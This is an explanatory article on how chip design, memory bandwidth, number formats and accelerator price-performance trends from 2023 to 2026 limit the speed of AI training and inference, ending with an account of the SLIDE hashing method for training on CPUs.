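# Faster chips, CPUs adapted to AI work, and the pace of AI progress

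## How a processor limits the speed of training and inference

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The large language models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude have billions of them, and nearly all the work of building and running such a model is multiplying weights by other numbers and adding up the results. Training sets the weights. The model processes trillions of words of text in batches, and after each batch the training software adjusts every weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model. AI companies do most of this arithmetic on graphics processors and similar chips, which improve nearly every year, and the makers of ordinary processors have begun adapting their own chips to the same work. How much these improvements could accelerate AI progress depends on which parts of the work a faster chip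 speeds up, and its advertised speed is often a poor guide to that.

### CPUs and GPUs

The central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose processor found in every computer. It runs operating systems, browsers and databases, whose code is full of branches, such as opening a file if it exists and reporting an error if it doesn't. To run this code quickly, a CPU has to finish each step of a single chain of instructions as early as possible. Designers therefore give much of the chip to caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data, and to circuitry that works out which instruction comes next. According to the *Introduction* to NVIDIA's GPU programming guide, a CPU can run a few tens of instruction chains, or threads, at once. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, runs thousands. Each thread is slower, but GPU designers devote transistors to arithmetic instead of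 caching and control, so a GPU does far more arithmetic in total for a similar price and power draw.

CPUs and GPUs also tend to use different memory. Data-center GPUs sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while most CPUs read from plug-in modules of ordinary memory. According to rough figures in Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), a current HBM stack holds 48 gigabytes and delivers about 1,600 gigabytes per second, while an ordinary module holds 64 gigabytes and delivers about 51 gigabytes per second. The newest NVIDIA GPUs carry eight HBM stacks.

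GPUs began as hardware for 3D graphics, where a chip does the same calculations for every pixel. In 2006 NVIDIA released CUDA, software that opened its GPUs to any kind of computation. GPUs suit neural networks because the thousands of multiplications inside one layer don't depend on each other and can run at the same time. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton convinced the field with *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, in which they trained a network of 60 million parameters to recognize objects in photographs. Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. A variant of the network won that year's main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and their patience, and that they expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and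 bigger datasets to become available." While the GPUs trained on one batch of images, the CPU prepared altered copies for the next.

Chips built or used mainly for AI arithmetic are called accelerators. They include GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The line between accelerators and CPUs has blurred somewhat because some CPUs now contain matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices* that, on Intel-type processors, these units remain largely confined to server models.

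### Operations, bytes and number formats

The usual unit of AI arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that need not be whole. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a chip does per second, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. A processor's other basic speed is its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can read from or write to its memory.

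Both depend on how many bits the computer uses to represent each number. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, a 16-bit number two, an 8-bit number one, and a 4-bit number half a byte. Using fewer bits means coarser rounding, but also less data to store and move, and simpler circuits. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps data on more than 180 accelerators, notes that neural networks tolerate rounding well enough that developers have moved steadily toward the shorter formats.

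Number format has a large effect on a chip's speed. NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 GPU that is still a common yardstick, peaks at 67 TFLOP/s in full 32-bit arithmetic, about 989 at 16 bits and about 1,979 at 8 bits. Because the peak varies thirtyfold within one chip, a figure in FLOP/s means little without its number format. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16 bits, with an asterisk. The starred figures apply only to matrices in which half the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip them. For ordinary matrices, the peak is half the starred figure.

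The sheet lists no 4-bit speed for the H100, but 4-bit numbers are still useful on it. Software can store the weights in 4 bits and expand them to 16 just before multiplying. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field (Patel and Singh, 2026), describes a method that compresses weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Storing weights in 4 bits doesn't speed up the arithmetic, but the chip reads only a quarter as many bytes of weights, which matters more than faster arithmetic for some jobs.

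### The roofline rule

Which jobs those are depends on arithmetic intensity: the number of operations a computation does for each byte it moves to or from memory. A chip that does many operations on each byte can keep its arithmetic circuits busy. If it does few, the circuits sit idle while the next bytes arrive. The roofline rule puts this in one line:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

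The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph. Attainable speed rises with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte of data moved to or from memory, until it levels off at the chip's peak speed. Computations on the slope are memory-bound, and those on the flat part are compute-bound.

At 16-bit precision, the H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second and fetch up to 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. A computation must therefore do at least about 295 operations per byte fetched to use the chip fully. This threshold varies with the chip and the number format. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of slides from a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, gives 5 to 10 operations per byte as typical, and the H100's threshold is near 10 for 64-bit scientific arithmetic on its ordinary circuits. The matrix units and short number formats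 that make the H100 good at AI raise the threshold, which makes the chip much harder to use fully.

The most common step in a neural network is multiplying a matrix of weights by a vector or another matrix. With a single vector (one column of numbers), each weight is used in only one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte. At the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, the roofline rule allows 3.35 TFLOP/s, about a third of one percent of the chip's peak. A chip with ten times the arithmetic throughput and the same memory bandwidth would be no faster at this step.

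Multiplying the matrix by many vectors at once raises the arithmetic intensity, because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, derives the effect for B vectors of length D and a matrix of D rows and F columns. The multiplication takes 2BDF operations and, at 16 bits per value, moves 2BD + 2DF + 2BF bytes. When B is much smaller than D and F, the 2DF term dominates, so the intensity is about B operations per byte. The H100 therefore needs a batch of about 300 vectors to become compute-bound. Storing the weights in 8 bits while calculating in 16 would cut that to about 150.

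Memory tends to become the bottleneck for both physical and economic reasons. Patel and Singh report that fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules of energy, while an arithmetic operation uses only a few. These figures are for an older manufacturing process, but the gap remains. Arithmetic has also improved faster than memory. By Ma and Patterson's count, the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, so the number of operations per byte needed to keep a chip busy rose almost fivefold. Manufacturers can lower that number by using faster memory. The H200, a later version of the H100, has the same arithmetic speed but faster memory, and *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts its threshold at about 206 operations per byte.

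### Training, prefill and decode

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token that passes through the model, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so running a model costs roughly 2 × parameters operations per token. Training costs three times as much. After the forward pass, the software works backward through the network to find how each weight affected the error, and this takes two further matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass: one to get the adjustment to the weights, one to hand the error back to the previous layer. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the standard estimate from this:

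training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The estimate leaves out attention, the part of the model in which each token draws on earlier ones. For a large model, attention dominates the computation only when training texts are longer than roughly 64,000 tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, the estimate should count only the active parameters. Mixtral, an open model of this type, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about as much computation as a 12.9-billion-parameter model but has to keep all 46.7 billion in memory.

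Training Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 500 years. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* calculates that a cluster of 8,960 Google TPUs, each with a peak of 459 TFLOP/s, would take 44 days, also at 40%. That percentage is a realistic allowance for communication between chips and everything else that keeps a large cluster below its peak. A single H100 running only large matrix multiplications reaches 80 to 85%.

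To compare clusters made of different chips, people convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. The 8,960 TPUs come to about 4,200. The measure works reasonably well for training, which is mostly compute-bound because each weight is applied to thousands of tokens at a time. It is less reliable for inference, much of which is limited by memory speed. An H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent at 16 bits, even though its memory is over 40% faster.

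Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's prompt. All the tokens are available from the start, so the chip handles them together and uses each weight it fetches for every token in the prompt. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. With a single user, each new token requires a round of matrix-vector multiplications, for which the chip must read the whole model from memory.

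An example makes the difference plain. Llama 3 8B, a smaller sibling with 8 billion parameters, takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and fits on one H100. At the chip's peak speeds, and leaving attention aside, the times are:

| Task | Time for the arithmetic | Time to read the weights | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill: read a 2,000-token prompt | 32 ms | 4.8 ms | Arithmetic |
| Decode: write one token for one user | 0.016 ms | 4.8 ms | Memory |
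| Decode: write one token for each of 300 users | 4.9 ms | 4.8 ms | Both about equally |

One user can therefore get at most about 210 tokens per second, however fast the processor does arithmetic. Storing each weight in 8 bits would double this limit, and using 4 bits would double it again.

Measurements in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* show that lowering the H200's clock speed, which slows its arithmetic but not its memory, slows the matrix multiplications in prefill. Those in single-user decode are limited by memory at any clock speed.

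Providers serve as many users together as they can, as the last row of the table suggests, but this helps less than the table implies. To avoid recomputing everything for each new token, the model stores intermediate results in a key-value cache and reads them back at every step. Each conversation needs its own cache, even though all users share the weights. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* explains that the attention calculation over this cache does only about one operation per byte in the basic design, no matter how many users there are. For Llama 3 8B, the cache for a conversation of 4,000 tokens takes up about 0.54 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so after loading the weights it has room for about 119 such conversations, well short of 300. Reading the full 80 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds per step and the arithmetic takes about 2, so even with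 its memory full, the chip spends most of its time moving data.

Prompt length and batch size affect how much arithmetic and memory speed limit each phase. *SPAD* (2025), a design study of chips specialized for prefill or decode, finds that very short prompts (such as 64 tokens) and very long ones make prefill more sensitive to memory speed, while large batches push decode toward the arithmetic limit. When a model runs across many GPUs, the time signals take to pass between chips adds a delay that depends on neither arithmetic nor memory speed. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that when providers spread a model over many chips to make it answer fast, its speed grows roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling every chip's bandwidth would make answers only about 26% faster.

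### Amdahl's law

The same kind of disappointment turns up in any job with several parts, and the computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the argument for it in 1967. Suppose a fraction p of a job's original running time goes to a part that someone then makes s times faster. The whole job speeds up by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a 60-minute commute consists of 45 minutes by train and 15 on foot, so p is 0.75. A train three times as fast cuts the ride to 15 minutes and the commute to 30, making the commute twice as fast. Tripling the train's speed again cuts the commute to 20 minutes, which is only 1.5 times as fast as before. Even an instantaneous train would leave the 15-minute walk, so no train can make the commute more than four times as fast. Successive improvements to the same part help less each time because that part takes up a smaller share of the remaining time.

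Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a task run one after another. When they overlap, the slowest part determines the total time, and speeding up the others doesn't reduce it. The roofline rule describes this overlapping case, in which the chip fetches the next bytes while it calculates on the last ones. Real systems fall somewhere in between. How To Scale Your Model observes that running two parts in sequence never takes more than twice as long as overlapping them perfectly.

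### Three meanings of "faster"

A claim that one machine is ten times faster than another can mean that it finishes a single job in a tenth of the time, finishes ten times as many jobs per second, or does ten times as much work per dollar. Latency is the time to finish one job, and throughput is the number of jobs finished per second. Price-performance is work per dollar, measured as peak arithmetic divided by the price of the chips.

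A chip's speed for each user and its total output can move in opposite directions. With one user, the H100 in the example above produces a token every 4.8 milliseconds. With 119 users, each waits 24 milliseconds per token, five times as long, but the chip's total output rises from about 210 tokens per second to about 5,000. The chip costs the same either way, so the company paying for it spends about 1/24 as much per token.

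The same distinction applies to training. If the developers of Llama 3 had rented half as many TPUs, training would have taken about 88 days instead of 44, at roughly the same total cost. If a new chip were as fast at half the price, the same budget would pay for twice as many chips, and a developer could train with twice the computation in 44 days.

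## AI accelerators from 2023 to 2026: what a dollar buys

The AI computing performance that an average dollar bought grew by about 49% a year after inflation between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, it doubled every 1.7 years. Buyers in the last quarter of 2025 got about 2.5 times as much for their money as buyers in the first quarter of 2023, which implies growth of only about 40% a year. This rate is lower because the average dipped before it rose. In early 2023, nearly a third of the money went to better-value chips that the H100 then crowded out.

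### A dollar-weighted average

Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides by the total price:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The average covers 24 chip models from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. It weights each chip by the money spent on it, so even an excellent chip has little effect if few people buy it. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 scores the same with 8-bit numbers (1,979 × 8) as with 16-bit ones (989 × 16), so switching to a shorter format does not in itself raise a chip's score.

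The table gives the main chips' scores at the end of 2025 and their shares of spending at two dates. The scores are scaled so that the H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Share of spending, Q2 2024 | Share of spending, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 (for the Chinese market) | 0.32 | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 70% | 1% |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 1.76 | 0% | 26% |
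| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.33 | 0% | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | under 1% | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 0% | 3% |
| All others | 2.42 | 19% | 15% |

Progress was uneven because these shares changed. From 2023 to mid-2024 the average improved by only 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100, whose price fell slowly, from about $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Then NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, took over the market, and the average roughly doubled in a year. The 49% figure is an average over both periods. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a slower long-term pace, a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year.

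Amazon's and Google's chips score high in good part because of how Epoch AI prices them. It prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's profit, but it prices the chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the cost of a Trainium2 to Amazon at about $4,000, compared with more than $20,000 for an H100. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, probably costs only about $6,000 to make.

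Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers spent about $53 billion on components in 2025, while its sales data show that buyers paid about $196 billion for AI chips. The two figures don't cover exactly the same companies, but they also indicate that manufacturing accounts for a minority of the price. Competition could therefore make AI computing much cheaper by cutting NVIDIA's margin, even without any advance in engineering.

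### Where the performance comes from

Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, the company's flagship in 2016. The GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance and costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars.

NVIDIA's transistor counts allow a rough breakdown of the 200-fold gain. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on a single piece of silicon, or die. The GB300 has 208 billion on two dies, each about as large as a chip factory's machines can print. The GB300 therefore has nearly 14 times as many transistors on about 2.6 times the area. The remaining factor of about 15 comes from more work per transistor, probably explained mostly by matrix units, which the P100 lacked, along with higher clock speeds and other design changes. Epoch AI's measure excludes the gain from shorter number formats. The P100's shortest fast format was 16 bits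 and the GB300's is 4, so the gain in operations per second is closer to 800-fold.

| Source of the gain, P100 to GB300 | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| Smaller, denser transistors | 5 |
| More silicon per chip | 2.6 |
| Matrix units, clock speed and other design changes | 15 |
| Shorter numbers (16 bits to 4) | 4 |
| All together, in operations per second | 800 |

The split between the rows is approximate, but other evidence supports a large role for matrix units. According to an analysis on the site of ALLPCB, a circuit-board maker, 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units is roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. On the H100 the ratio is about 15. A factor of two comes from halving the number of bits, and the remaining factor of about seven comes from the matrix units.

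Some of these gains won't recur. Designers can get the gain from first adding matrix units only once. Epoch AI judges that there is little or no room to shorten numbers below today's 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Even if models could run on single bits, going from 4 bits to 1 would allow only two more doublings.

The GB300's score of 2.33 in the first table already depends on a short format, 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA rates it at about 15,000 TFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers but only about 5,000 with 8-bit ones, the same as the cheaper GB200. For a developer who works in 8 bits, the score falls by a third, to about 1.55, which is worse than the GB200's. Because the GB300 took more than half of all spending in late 2025, rating it at 8 bits also reduces the rise in average performance per dollar since early 2023, from 2.5-fold to about 2.1-fold.

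Adding silicon is easier to repeat, but a chip with twice the silicon costs more to make and draws more power. Between the H100 and the GB200, the transistor count rose 2.6-fold and peak 8-bit performance rose about 2.5-fold, so performance per transistor barely changed. NVIDIA made both chips with versions of the same manufacturing process and got most of the gain by joining two dies.

These peak figures exclude memory and the links between chips, and memory bandwidth has kept falling further behind arithmetic speed. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture investor Wing VC, arithmetic speed at the shortest number formats rose at least 56-fold from NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 to its newest generation, Rubin, while memory bandwidth rose 11-fold.

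### More chips and better chips

The total computing power that chip companies sell has grown much faster than its price has fallen. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew much faster in 2023, about sixfold, when the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had not yet booked any revenue from Rubin in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

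Growth in the amount of AI computing power sold came mainly from higher spending in 2024, but in 2025 better performance per dollar contributed more. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Spending tripled in 2024, while performance per dollar rose by only 23%. In 2025, spending rose by about 63% and performance per dollar by 91%.

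Counting physical chips instead of dollars gives a similar picture of two roughly equal contributions. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. In a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips in them rose about 1.6-fold a year, as reported in Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, which leaves about the same factor for better chips. Hardware costs and power needs doubled every year. (For individual training runs there is also a third contribution, longer training, to which an Epoch AI analysis cited by Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, attributes about a third of the growth.)

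Individual companies can differ widely from the average. OpenAI tripled its data-center power in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that its computing capacity grew about fourfold, so most of the growth came from installing more hardware. The chip designer Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing capacity of these shipments doubled because the newer chips were also faster.

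### Peak speed and useful work

All the figures so far describe how fast chips could calculate if they never had to wait for memory. In November 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI published an estimate closer to what the chips can do for users. He estimated their capacity to run AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own by running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, this capacity grew an estimated 4.6-fold across all AI chips sold to date, while the chips' combined peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

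The estimate that the total power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year uses an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The index rates each chip by how many agent requests it could serve at once, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier conversation already in the key-value cache and adds only about 1,000 new tokens. On this workload a GB300 could serve as many requests as eight H200s, though its 8-bit peak is only about 2.5 times as high. In mid-2026 Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for agents. The 90% interval for the growth is 4.2 to 5.1, which reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold.

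Memory size explains much of the gap, because the cache gets only the space left over by the model's weights. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, replays 393 recorded coding-agent sessions on different chips. In its tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, the median request contained 88,000 tokens and the median reply 413. A group of eight B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of cached conversation, against 22 million for eight B200s, even though a B300 has only 50% more memory than a B200.

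Eight B300s have about 50% more memory than eight B200s but roughly twice as much room for the cache, because the model takes up the same space on both. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Eight B200s have about 1,540 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 740 for the cache. Eight B300s have about 2,300 gigabytes, which leaves about 1,500. In the tests, the B300s served 384 agents at once and found 91% of the tokens they needed in their own fast memory. The B200s served 196 agents, found 73% of the tokens in their own memory, and had to fetch nearly 20% from the slower memory attached to the CPU.

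Links between chips help in a similar way. H200s usually work in groups of eight, and each group needs its own copy of the model. NVIDIA's GB300 system joins 72 GPUs with fast links so they can share one copy, which leaves more memory free on each GPU. NVIDIA credits these links and 4-bit arithmetic for the GB300 running up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. That figure comes from a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, but it is the largest gain at one speed requirement, and NVIDIA chose to advertise it.

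Price comparisons show similar gains. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU comparison*, generating a million tokens costs 6 to 10 times less on the GB300 than on the H200, depending on how quickly each user wants an answer. At a medium speed, it costs $0.29 on the GB300 and $2.88 on the H200. For Qwen3.5, another Chinese open model, Quilici and colleagues find that a B300 working in 4 bits gives 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100. Based on Epoch AI's peak figures, the expected gain would be a little over 2 times.

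Part of that is due to software rather than hardware. Programmers put most of their effort into the newest chips, and Quilici and colleagues note that neither NVIDIA nor the maintainers of a leading open-source serving program have focused on tuning the H100's generation for Kimi K3, one of the largest new models. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that better software alone doubled NVIDIA's throughput on unchanged hardware. Epoch AI's index avoids this problem by leaving software out, but that makes it less realistic. When Epoch AI's researchers checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

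A jump on this scale may not happen again soon. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, while the total grew 4.6-fold. By Epoch AI's index, NVIDIA's next step, from the GB300 to the Rubin generation's VR200, is a 2.2-fold gain per GPU, compared with an 8-fold gain from the H200 to the GB300.

### Memory, packaging, power and buildings

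A new chip's effect depends on how many units companies can make and plug in. In late 2025 the tightest limit was probably the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI reports that three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and quotes a Micron executive who called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. The extra memory that makes new chips so good for agents also worsens the shortage. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes, against 80 for an H100, so the same number of chips needs 3.6 times as much memory. The three companies also supply phones, cars and game consoles, and AI demand pushed up prices for all of these in 2025.

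The finished memory goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures almost all the world's AI chips. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared base, close enough for very fast connections. Chips with two dies and more memory take up more room on the base, so growth in performance also uses up packaging capacity. This limit is somewhat flexible, though. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year, but You et al. estimate that it got about 2 million.

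A dollar's worth of AI chips needs roughly as much electricity as it used to, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate. Demand for power therefore rises with spending on chips, even though the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much work per watt as the A100 of 2020. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data center uses about twice as much power as the chips inside it, because of cooling, networking and other equipment. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculated that all the AI chips sold by then would draw over 10 gigawatts by themselves, which implies more than 20 gigawatts when the other equipment is included.

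Demand for computing is rising quickly as well. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considers how much agent work the world's chips could support and concludes that, on current trends, a shortage is likely near. A new one-gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build. It can power about 500,000 accelerators at roughly 2,000 watts each, including overheads. If they are GB300s, that is about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

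A company that starts work on a gigawatt site in December 2026 will therefore be filling it with chips in early 2029. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, a dollar would by then buy about 2.3 times as much performance. But the site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, so its output depends on computation per watt. If that kept growing by about 32% a year, the rate between the A100 and the B200, it would be only 1.8 times as high by then.

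## SLIDE: training on a CPU by skipping most of the arithmetic

New accelerators speed up training mainly by doing more arithmetic per second. SLIDE (Sub-Linear Deep Learning Engine), a 2019 program from researchers at Rice University and Intel, instead skips more than 99% of the multiplications when training certain neural networks on an ordinary CPU. The claim in Tom's Hardware's *New Algorithm Makes CPUs 15 Times Faster Than GPUs in Some AI* comes from a 2021 version. The 15-fold figure is a real measurement, but it comes from one small language task and compares SLIDE's shortcut on a CPU with the full calculation on a GPU from 2017.

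Ryan Spring and Anshumali Shrivastava published the basic method in 2017. According to the page for their code, *LSH DeepLearning*, it needed only 5% of the multiplications and on average stayed within 1% of the original model's accuracy. But it had not beaten a GPU in practice. In *SLIDE*, Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019) set out to turn this reduction in arithmetic into faster training.

### How SLIDE finds the neurons it needs

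A layer of a neural network consists of neurons, each with its own list of weights. The weighted sum of a neuron's inputs, called its activation, tends to be large when the weights and the input point in similar directions. In a very wide layer, only a few neurons have large activations for any one input, and a network can still learn well if the software ignores the others at each step. The hard part is finding those few without calculating every activation, since calculating them all would cancel the saving.

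SLIDE does this with locality-sensitive hashing. A hash function turns a piece of data into a short code, which a program can use as an address in a table. Most hash functions scatter similar items at random, but locality-sensitive ones tend to give similar items the same code. One of them, SimHash, picks a random direction and records only whether a vector points toward it or away from it. Two vectors separated by an angle θ get the same result with probability

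p = 1 − θ/180°

A single result separates good neurons from bad ones only weakly, so SLIDE combines K results into one code. A neuron matches the input only if all K results agree, which has probability p^K. With K = 9, as in one of the experiments, a neuron whose weights lie 18° from the input has p = 0.9 and matches 39% of the time. An unrelated neuron, at 90°, has p = 0.5 and matches 0.2% of the time, so one lookup is about 200 times as likely to retrieve the first neuron.

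A single table with a 39% chance of finding a good neuron would still miss many of them. SLIDE therefore keeps L tables, each with its own random directions, and a search of all of them finds a neuron with probability 1 − (1 − p^K)^L. With 50 tables, the search almost certainly finds the neuron at 18°, but it also has a 9% chance of finding the unrelated one. In practice SLIDE stops searching as soon as it has enough neurons.

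Training goes as follows:

1. SLIDE hashes every neuron's weights and files the neuron's number under the resulting code in each table.
2. For each training example, it hashes the input to the layer with the same functions and collects the neurons filed under the matching codes, taking the tables in random order.
3. It calculates the activations of those neurons and treats all the others as zero.
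4. It compares the output with the correct answer, passes the error back through the active neurons, and adjusts only their weights.
5. From time to time it hashes the neurons again, because their weights have changed. It does this first after 50 batches and then at growing intervals, since weights change less as training goes on.

Each example in a batch runs on its own CPU thread. Threads would normally have to wait for one another to combine their adjustments, but SLIDE lets each thread update the shared weights as soon as it is ready, a technique called Hogwild. Sometimes two threads change the same weight at once and one adjustment is lost, but each example changes so few weights that this happens too rarely to harm the training.

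### How much arithmetic it saves

Amazon-670K, the larger of Chen and colleagues' two datasets, is used to train a network to suggest related products to someone looking at a given product. The network has one output neuron for each of 670,091 products. A typical input has about 75 nonzero numbers. These feed a hidden layer of 128 neurons, which feeds the outputs. SLIDE computes only about 3,000 of the outputs for each example.

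| Multiplications for one example (forward pass) | Full calculation | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer: 75 × 128 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Output layer: 670,091 × 128, or 3,000 × 128 | 85,771,648 | 384,000 |
| Total | 85.8 million | 0.39 million |

SLIDE does about 1/218 of the multiplications, not counting the work of hashing, and it saves a similar proportion in the backward pass. Yet it was only about 10 times as fast as ordinary software on the same CPU.

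Maintaining the tables accounts for part of the gap. On the smaller dataset, hashing and filing all 205,443 output neurons took 18 seconds. Memory is the larger problem. In a batch of 256 examples, ordinary software can fetch each output weight once and use it 256 times. With SLIDE, an average output neuron is active for only 1.1 of the 256 examples (256 × 3,000 / 670,091), so by the roofline rule, memory speed limits how fast the program runs. Chen and colleagues' measurements also show that waiting for memory was the largest source of wasted time.

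### The race against a V100

The test machine had two 22-core Intel processors and one NVIDIA V100, the leading data-center GPU at the time. The GPU ran TensorFlow, Google's neural network software, and calculated every output. SLIDE reached any given accuracy 1.8 times as fast as the GPU on Delicious-200K, a dataset of web bookmarks, and 2.7 times as fast on Amazon-670K. Better memory handling and vector instructions raised the Amazon-670K speedup to 3.5 times. Chen and colleagues summarize the result as 1 hour for SLIDE against 3.5 hours for the GPU, although their detailed results give 2 hours against 5.5 before these improvements.

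SLIDE was also over 10 times as fast as TensorFlow on the same 44 cores, partly because it kept them busier. With 32 threads, TensorFlow used 32% of the cores' capacity, while SLIDE used 85%.

SLIDE was about as accurate as TensorFlow after the same number of training steps, so the shortcut did not slow learning. Choosing outputs by hashing also worked much better than choosing them at random, a common shortcut that TensorFlow offers on GPUs. Random choice needed about 20% of the outputs for decent accuracy and still ended up less accurate than SLIDE, which used about 0.5%.

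The 15-fold figure comes from *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021), in which Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues rewrote SLIDE for newer Intel servers. The table gives the speed of one training pass through the data, with TensorFlow on one V100 equal to 1.

| Dataset and task | Original SLIDE, 112 cores | 2021 version, 48 cores | 2021 version, 112 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-670K: related products | 1.1 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
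| WikiLSHTC-325K: Wikipedia categories | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Text8: predicting neighboring words | 4.7 | 9.2 | 15.5 |

The rewrite made SLIDE 2 to 7 times as fast on the same hardware. A factor of about 1.7 came from using 16-bit numbers and vector instructions, which apply one operation to 16 numbers at once. On Text8, storing the weights in 16 bits made training 2.8 times slower, so the team used 16 bits only for the activations there.

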